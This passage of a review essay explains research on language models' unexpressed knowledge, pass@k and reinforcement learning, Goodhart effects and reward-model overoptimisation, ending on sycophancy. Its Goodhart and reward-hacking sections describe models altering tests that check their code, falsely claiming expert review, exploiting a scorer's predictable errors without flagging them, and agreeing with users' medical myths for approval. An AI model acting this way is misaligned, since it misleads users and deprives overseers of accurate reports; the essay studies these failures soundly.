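| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

Calderon and colleagues use "recall failure" only for facts that the model still misses after thinking, though facts that it recalls only with thinking are also recall failures in the ordinary sense.

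Frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% even with it. Scale mainly improved storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts the models had stored.

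Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had usually taken mistakes about rare facts as a sign that models lacked the capacity to store those facts.

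Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four. A model could also guess the missing name from the passage, although the researchers tried to choose names that the passage did not give away. The difference in strictness can't explain the whole gap, though. GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the questions followed the order of the original text, and 74% when they reversed it.

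The results with thinking also suggest that the models had stored many of the facts they missed. Thinking helped models optimised for it recover 40–65% of the missed facts that they had stored, but only 5–20% of those that they had not. It made their answers more consistent, which suggests that it didn't work mainly by producing a wider range of guesses, since that should have made the answers more varied. The models might instead have worked out the answers from other facts, but Calderon and colleagues thought improved recall was the simpler explanation because the questions don't need several steps of reasoning.

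### Cueing the first token

A person who can't remember a name may recall it after hearing its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave a similar cue to 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. Their main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

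The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three English question sets. For 13 of the 16 models, including the largest, it corrected 40–50%. Starting the response with random tokens lowered accuracy.

The first token could give away part of the answer. A model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the answer. To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their cues. A question about an Olympic host might get "P" for Paris in one run and "L" for London in another. They compared correct and incorrect cues to which the model had assigned about equal probability before seeing them.

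The four models tested changed their answers about equally often after correct and incorrect cues. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, changed 74% of its answers after a correct cue and 78% after an incorrect one. But the models continued more confidently after the correct cue in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence that they had some knowledge of the answer, but the effect is modest, and much of the cue's benefit may come from the information it supplies.

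Sok and colleagues also let the models reason in writing, without any cue, and sampled 16 attempts at each question. For Llama-3.1 8B, at least one attempt was correct for 77% of the errors that the cue had fixed, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue therefore tends to fix errors that the model can also fix without it, though some of the correct answers among the 16 attempts may be guesses.

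The method can't improve a chatbot directly, because someone must already know the answer to supply the cue. When the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the continuation it was most confident in, it improved little, because it was usually still more confident in its original wrong start than in the correct one.

### Pass@k and repeated attempts

For mathematics and programming, researchers usually look for unexpressed skill by giving a model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

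pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 18%, and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Researchers don't know the true success rate, so they estimate pass@k by drawing n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k attempts from those n that contain a correct one. They then average the estimates over the problems.

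A user who asks once gets a correct answer at the pass@1 rate. Pass@100 is useful to someone who can check all 100 answers, for example by running code against tests. Without such a check, the user may not know which answer to trust.

High values of k also reward guessing. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k can therefore overstate a model's skill unless someone also checks the working.

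One model can be better at k = 1 and another at k = 100. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 2% of attempts. After training, it solves half of the problems on 50% of attempts and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 25%, but its pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%.

### What reinforcement learning adds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern in real models. The researchers compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For code and for problems with images, they mostly compared non-base models before and after this training, because other developers had rarely applied it directly to base models for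 those tasks.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

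To check whether the base models were merely guessing, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems each model had solved in two of the benchmarks. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and to 5 of the 6 from AIME, excluding one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but the pattern also appeared in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

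"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to find solutions they could already find, without teaching fundamentally new reasoning. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this comparison used only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

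If they are right, even the trained models leave a lot of skill unexpressed. For each of the six training algorithms they compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

Researchers disagree about whether this limit is fundamental. ProRL is a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the 2025 ProRL paper argues that models trained this way can solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model.

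A theoretical argument supports them. Reinforcement learning reinforces solutions that the model itself produces, so a model that never produces a correct one receives no reward to learn from. But a model can sometimes learn the parts of a problem separately. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on sub-tasks a model can already solve lets it build chains of reasoning that were absent before. For example, a base model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time.

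Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how one defines ability. The base model could already perform every step, and with enough attempts it would solve the problem. But nobody will draw a million samples, and at k = 256 the model would appear unable to solve it. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many failed attempts are enough to conclude that a model lacks an ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, citing evidence that models can learn to combine skills from their original training but describing it as unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

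Another approach is to try to get the same improvement without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du "sharpened" a base model's probabilities by raising the probability of each complete response to a power and rescaling the results. With a power of 4, two responses with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 84% and 16%. Computing this for every possible response is impossible, so their method approximates the sharpened probabilities by repeatedly redrawing parts of a response and accepting or rejecting the changes. They reported results close to those of reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. However, sharpening favours whatever is already most likely, so it would also raise a myth that a model repeats 70% of the time to 97%.

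Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much smaller gains from this method. It recovered only 18–27% of the improvement from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, depending on the model, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. With this method, 22% of AIME responses had no final answer, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling, so it might do better with a limit above the 8,192 tokens they allowed.

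They then looked at which of the trained model's choices mattered. Their main comparison used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 120 AIME problems. The base model and the trained model read the same partial solution. If the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model.

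| | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually began with "Alright", and this word alone recovered 35% of the improvement. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have had the skill that it brought out. The later tokens are harder to interpret. Using the base model's own preferred tokens where the two models disagreed gave only 14.7%, so the trained model must have contributed useful choices. Copying the trained model's habits was not enough either. It often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain points cut its score to 4.5%.

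With 256 attempts, the base model scored 61.6%, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead was statistically significant over the trained model but not over the base model. This suggests that the trained model's choices can be useful on problems it rarely solves by itself, though Zhang and colleagues note that the result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model lacks.

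*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a problem is to what the base model can already do. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. When the base model already solves a problem sometimes, reinforcement learning mostly makes it succeed more often. On problems near the limit of the model's ability, training may also combine existing skills to produce answers that the base model would almost never have given.

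### Recall failures and proxy objectives

Most of the factual gaps are recall failures, because the correct answer would have scored higher in training than the wrong one. Web pages about the Volvo B58 presumably don't say that BMW makes it, and there is no reason for a rater to prefer that answer or for an answer key to list it. Next-token prediction also rewards the true answer for the facts that Calderon and colleagues took from Wikipedia, since that answer is in the text. The first-token errors are probably a mixture of recall failures and missing knowledge, since some of the correct answers after a cue are likely to be guesses.

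Questions that reverse the order of the original text are a partial exception. A sentence saying that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk trains a model to predict "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but not "Oasis" after "Boardwalk". Some researchers therefore blame next-token prediction for models' trouble with reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues found that these questions were generally no harder than others in multiple-choice form, so the models had apparently learned the connection in both directions. That result is compatible with the researchers' explanation, because the proxy may give a model too little practice at producing the true answer here, even though it doesn't reward a false one.

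Post-training may also contribute to the gap. Calderon and colleagues mention that teaching a model new facts at this stage may make it worse at using old ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether post-training widened the gap.

The case for attributing the gap to a proxy objective is stronger in mathematics, where next-token prediction rewards a base model for imitating careless solutions as well as good ones. When developers rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct answers instead, its pass@1 nearly doubled while its pass@256 hardly changed, as one would expect if the model already had the skill but imitation had kept it from using it reliably. The effect of "Alright" also fits, because the word may make a careful solution a more natural continuation. But a model that was already solving problems as well as it could, and often made mistakes,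 would also improve if training reinforced its successful attempts, so these results don't show how much of the gap comes from imitation.

Reinforcement learning also optimizes a proxy, the average reward, which is the same as pass@1. Raising the success rate on one problem from 40% to 80% adds 0.4 to the total reward, while dropping from 2% to zero on another subtracts only 0.02. Training can therefore eliminate rare successes with little effect on the score, which may be part of the reason Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall. This helps a student who asks once, but a mathematician with software that can check hundreds of attempted proofs might lose the only one that would have worked.

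## What happens when a proxy score is optimised

Reinforcement learning can eliminate a rare correct answer even when every reward is accurate. Real rewards are often inaccurate, which adds another problem. Optimising a score means searching for high-scoring answers, which developers may do by training a model or by sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The answers with the highest scores tend to include many that the scorer has overrated. Whether optimisation makes the answers better or worse depends largely on the kind of error in the score.

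### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. It describes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

Suppose a reward model's rating of a medical answer equals the answer's true quality plus random noise. The top-rated answer out of many is probably good, but noise has probably also raised its rating, so its true quality is likely to be lower than its rating. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

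In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes answers into a range where the earlier relationship between proxy score and quality no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons people made, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Training against it then produces answers far longer than any that people compared, at lengths where extra words no longer help. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

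Length can also illustrate causal Goodhart, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Well-informed people may write longer answers because they have more to say. If so, picking the longest of several existing answers will tend to yield an informative one. But telling a model to write at least 500 words may only add padding, because the requirement doesn't give the model more information.

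In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the proxy. A company could fill the web with praise for its useless remedy, expecting models trained on web text to repeat it. The model being trained can also exploit the proxy, for example by falsely claiming that a cardiologist has checked its answer, or by altering the tests meant to check its code. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied were too weak for such strategies. They warned that later systems might manage them, and that the trends they had measured might then no longer hold.

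### When the error is random noise

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let V be an answer's true value, E the scorer's error and U = V + E the proxy score. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. To find the expected V of an answer with score u, take the quantity V − bU, where b is a constant. Its covariance with U is

cov(V − bU, U) = var(V) − b[var(V) + var(E)],

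which is zero when b = var(V)/(var(V) + var(E)). Because these variables are jointly normal, zero covariance makes V − bU independent of U. Its average is therefore zero whatever the score, and

expected V given U = u  =  u × var(V)/(var(V) + var(E)).

If V and E both have a variance of 1, U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and the expected V of an answer is half its U. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has a U of about 4.6 and a V of about 2.3.

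| Answers sampled | Average U of the top scorer | Its average V | Average V with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The proxy overstates the gain in V by a factor of two, but V keeps rising for as long as optimisation continues. If this were the only kind of error, a developer should optimise as hard as the budget allows, then halve the reported improvement to estimate the true gain.

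*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat and advises "just use Bayes". This is compatible with Manheim and Garrabrant's view that it is unavoidable, because the two claims concern different losses. The formula above is the Bayesian correction, which reduces the misleading 4.6 to an accurate 2.3. It can't recover the difference between 2.3 and the 3.2 a perfect scorer would have achieved, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction improves the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a developer who knows that a reward model is unreliable on legal questions can discount its high scores there more heavily.

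### Heavy-tailed errors

Gao and colleagues pointed out that if independent normal noise were the only problem, quality would always rise with the proxy score. When quality falls as the proxy score rises, either the noise has a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved.

The probability of a normally distributed error falls very quickly as the error grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so huge values are rare but not negligible. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1, while V remains normal. Among 1,000 answers, the largest error is typically around 40, but the largest V is only about 3.2. The top-scoring answer then nearly always has an enormous error and a true value close to average. More samples make the problem worse, since the largest error among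 a million answers is typically above 1,000.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version of this. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises without limit, the expected V of the answers that reach it returns to the average for all answers, so the optimisation achieves nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the expected V instead grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found an even worse result for some power-law errors (those whose probability falls as a power of their size). When their tail is heavier than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

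Developers usually try to limit such damage by penalising a model for moving far from its starting point. They measure the distance by KL divergence. If the starting model gives answer y with probability Q(y) and the trained model gives it with probability P(y), then

KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically.

Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model produces an answer with a reward above one million once in a trillion attempts, as it would under the 1/x² rule. If training raises this to once in 100,000, these answers alone add at least 10 points to the average reward. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 still come from the original distribution. Average quality also hardly changes, so the model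 earns a much higher reward without becoming more useful. With normally distributed rewards, extreme values are so improbable that making them even slightly common requires a large KL divergence.

The theorem shows only that such models exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The reward distributions were mostly close to normal, though one test, of the larger model on random token strings, was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that would get unusually high rewards from the larger model. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. A chatbot that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward for a large KL divergence of 13 nats.

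This is somewhat reassuring about heavy tails, but only for two models from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also conceded that their favourable results require the error to be independent of the answer's quality, which seems not to hold in practice.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Even a modest error in a proxy score can make quality fall if the error grows in the direction optimisation pushes. Suppose an answer L hundred words long has a true quality of V = 4L − L², and people have compared only answers of up to 100 words. In that range, quality rises from 0 to 3, and a reward model that learns the straight line U = 3L is never wrong by more than 0.25. Optimising for U keeps making the answers longer. True quality peaks at 4 when they reach 200 words and falls to zero at 400, where the reward model gives a score of 12.

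Manheim and Garrabrant call this cause of extremal Goodhart "model insufficiency". The reward model lacks a term, here −L², that hardly mattered in the range of its training data. Testing it on more answers of up to 100 words would not have revealed the problem. The kind of Bayesian correction that works for random noise would not help either, because the error at 400 words can't be estimated from the error at 100.

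### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this pattern in 2022. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called this the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised answers against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

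They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and software returns the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the returned answers move away from the model's usual ones, and the KL divergence has a simple formula. For any answer, let r be the share of the model's answers that score lower. For an ordinary answer, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below r only if all n do, which has probability rⁿ, so its probability density is nrⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nrⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. Since the average of ln r for those answers is −1/n,

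KL = ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula gives a divergence from the starting model of 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 nats for the best of 60,000. The true divergence can be smaller if some answers have equal scores.

Gold scores rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, measuring distance as d = √KL and setting the starting model's gold score to zero. The constants α and β in these curves depend on the method and the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

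| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β ln d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or about 150 samples, with a gold score of 1. The gain would disappear entirely at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples. Going slightly past the peak would therefore lower the gold score only a little, but the proxy score would keep rising, so it couldn't be used to tell when the peak had passed.

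The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they did not expect it to hold near that point.

Larger proxies mainly reduced β, which made the gold score peak later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

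Gao and colleagues interpreted β mostly as extremal Goodhart. This fits the fact that β falls as the proxy reward model gets larger, since a larger model could learn a more accurate rule, but they did not test the interpretation directly. If it is right, collecting fresh comparisons during training should help. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each, with the same α and β, the total gain is k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), which exceeds the single-stage gain by βd ln k. This can't hold for very large k, because the formula doesn't hold at short distances.

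Their data includes an example of how the search affects a single answer, using the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Answers sampled | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
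| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The language model produced the right answer within ten attempts, but a search over more attempts selected "a tornado" instead. Scores for a single question are more erratic than the averages, as the later rows show. The gold model also made mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment did not capture differences between the gold labels and what people want.

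### Later evidence on the curves

Many developers now train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls here too. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted this pattern well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seems better established than the exact formula.

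Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a question that the 2022 experiments had left without a clear answer, namely how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M. In their theory, the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A comparison gives information only about the two answers in it, so M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and even the best of those is limited. Moving a KL distance K from the starting model also allows only a limited gain. If every answer is relevant to the prompt, the two limits combine into

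gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2M))).

Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation extracts nothing more from the data and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The ceiling also rises very slowly, from 3.8σ with 600 comparisons to 5.2σ with 300,000.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found the best gold score for each amount of data, using up to 8,192 samples per question. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The difference between the √(ln M) and ln M curves was not statistically significant for that proxy, but it was for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held, though the curve fit slightly less closely, when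 noise changed a third of the gold model's labels.

The evidence for very slow growth is strong in this setting, but the cause is less certain. The researchers took 300 comparisons from every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, and some of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of prompts. They also reweighted and selected sampled answers without training a language model, and they list tests with human preferences as future work.

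### Whether a proxy can be safe to optimise

The measured curves don't show whether a better proxy could avoid the decline. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied this question mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or, for a chatbot, each answer.) If no such switch exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

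One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

If policies can use any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks all individual answers correctly. Suppose a harmful myth, a vague answer and a correct answer have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. A model that is always vague has an average value of 1 and an average score of 1.5. A model that gives the correct answer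 60% of the time and the myth 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both. The second model's answers are better on average, but its score is lower.

The general result holds because an expected reward is an average weighted by probabilities, so it changes linearly with them. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other.

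Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is conservative. A proxy fails it if any harmful change exists, even one that training would never make. Almost every useful proxy is hackable by this definition, including those that made InstructGPT better, so the definition can't separate good proxies from bad ones. The result is also less severe when there are only finitely many policies, as when a company picks one of five finished models by its test score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the theorem for that case. Under a mild condition, it guarantees a nontrivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward, though knowing that such a proxy exists isn't enough to find it.

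*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test for reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy. On the best-of-n curve, reward hacking begins only beyond d = α/β, at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Between the peak and that point, the model is overoptimised because further optimisation lowers the true reward, but the true reward is still higher than it was at the start.

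### Changing weights, selecting samples and rewriting prompts

Developers can optimise a proxy by changing a model's weights, by selecting among its samples, or by rewriting the prompt it receives with every request. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so KL is a poor way to compare methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores were more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

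*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) extends the comparison to prompts. The paper has no new experiments on language models, but a small calculation with five possible outputs shows why no method is always the safest.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
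| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward starts at 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs. When best-of-n selects by this proxy, the true reward reaches 0.68 with eight samples, then falls towards 0.10 as nearly every selected output becomes e. Simulated training, which can adjust all five probabilities flexibly, peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Simulated prompting can shift the probabilities only along one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. It ends at 0.60 because it can't put all the probability on e.

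Proxy B overrates the most common output, and the same limits do not protect against this error. The prompting stand-in ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87. Selection and flexible adjustment also get worse from the start. The stand-ins are simple formulas, so the figures don't measure how often real prompts or training runs go wrong. They show that the ranking of methods can depend on which outputs the proxy scores wrongly.

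Distance from the starting model is an unreliable guide for the same reason. In another of Wahi's examples, a change of 0.28 nats reduces the overestimate by moving probability away from an overrated output, while a change of only 0.013 nats increases it by moving probability towards that output. If the scorer's errors lie within a range of width w, the average overestimate can change by at most w√(KL/2), where KL is the distance in nats. This limit is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats, but for the best of 1,000 samples it is 1.7 times the range, which is more than the average could change anyway.

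The methods also differ in which mistakes they are likely to produce. Best-of-n can return only what the starting model writes, so a flawed answer that appears once in a million attempts will rarely turn up among 100 samples. Training can make that answer common, and so can a new prompt, sometimes with a single added line, so limiting the length of edits doesn't limit the change in behaviour. An advantage of prompts is that people can read them. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

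Companies often combine the methods, which can compound an error. A prompt may make the model give an overrated answer more often, selection may then favour that answer, and training on the selected answers may build that tendency into the weights.

### A model that knows the scorer's mistakes

This can happen even when the model doesn't understand its scorer. In the sponge example, the language model wrote its answers without any information about the reward model, and selection happened to pick answers that the reward model had scored wrongly. A model that represents both the true answer and the scorer's likely error can write answers that exploit that error, without relying on chance.

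Suppose the rater who believes that coughing can stop a heart attack scores two answers. The correct answer has a true value of 8 and the myth has a true value of 2, but the rater overrates the myth by 7 points, so the correct answer scores 8 and the myth scores 9. A model that has learned the medical facts but not the rater's belief has no basis for predicting a higher score for the myth. A model that has learned both can give the myth and score one point higher.

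Errors that a model can predict are more dangerous in training than errors it can't. A tired rater's occasional slips favour no particular kind of answer, so they tend to cancel out over many ratings. But a reward model makes the same mistake every time it sees the same answer, and a rater with a false belief errs nearly as consistently, so a model can learn to produce answers that score higher because of these errors. Models trained on people's approval may learn to agree with users in this way.

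A score can also fail to reward good work over bad. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that a flawed scorer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same reward. If the fabrication is easier to produce, training may favour it even in a model that could have written the proof. They also suggest that learning such shortcuts can teach a model to treat satisfying the evaluator as a separate problem from doing the task. This is a hypothesis about what happens inside models, and high scores alone can't confirm it.

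A model that had learned this distinction would have the information needed to flag the scorer's mistakes to its developers. But training on the flawed score does not reward flagging them, and if the developers corrected the scorer as a result, the model would lose the extra points.

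## Rewarding answers that people or graders approve of

The scores used to train chatbots often reflect people's approval, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Suppose a user writes that coughing hard can stop a heart attack and asks for the model's opinion. One answer corrects the mistake and says to call an ambulance instead. Another agrees, thanks the user for the tip and adds some convincing detail. If raters give the true answer 0.6 on average and the pleasing one 0.8, training favors the pleasing one, even though the model has learned enough cardiology to write either.

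### How a small preference grows in training

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the usual way to turn raters' comparisons into rewards, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the pleasing answer has a reward of 0.8 on this scale and the other answer has 0.6, raters choose the pleasing one 55% of the time. Reward model training infers rewards from raters' choices, so a 55–45 split becomes a reward gap of 0.2.

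Developers then train the language model to maximise its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose these are the only two answers and the model starts by giving the pleasing one with probability q₀. The slope of the objective is zero when the new probability q satisfies

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × e^(0.2/β).

| Penalty β | Pleasing answer after training, from 30% | From 5% |
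|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 74% |

With a weak penalty, a slight preference among raters for one answer makes the model almost certain to give it. The formula has no term for what the model knows. More medical knowledge might lower the answer's starting probability from 30% to 5%, but training would still raise it from there.

Whether training makes the pleasing answer more or less likely depends on which answer raters prefer. If they looked up the claim and marked the pleasing answer down to 0.5, training with β = 0.1 would cut its probability from 30% to 14%. Training on approval can therefore correct myths as well as spread them. It does harm on questions where raters share the mistake, can't check the answer, or like being agreed with.

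### Sycophancy

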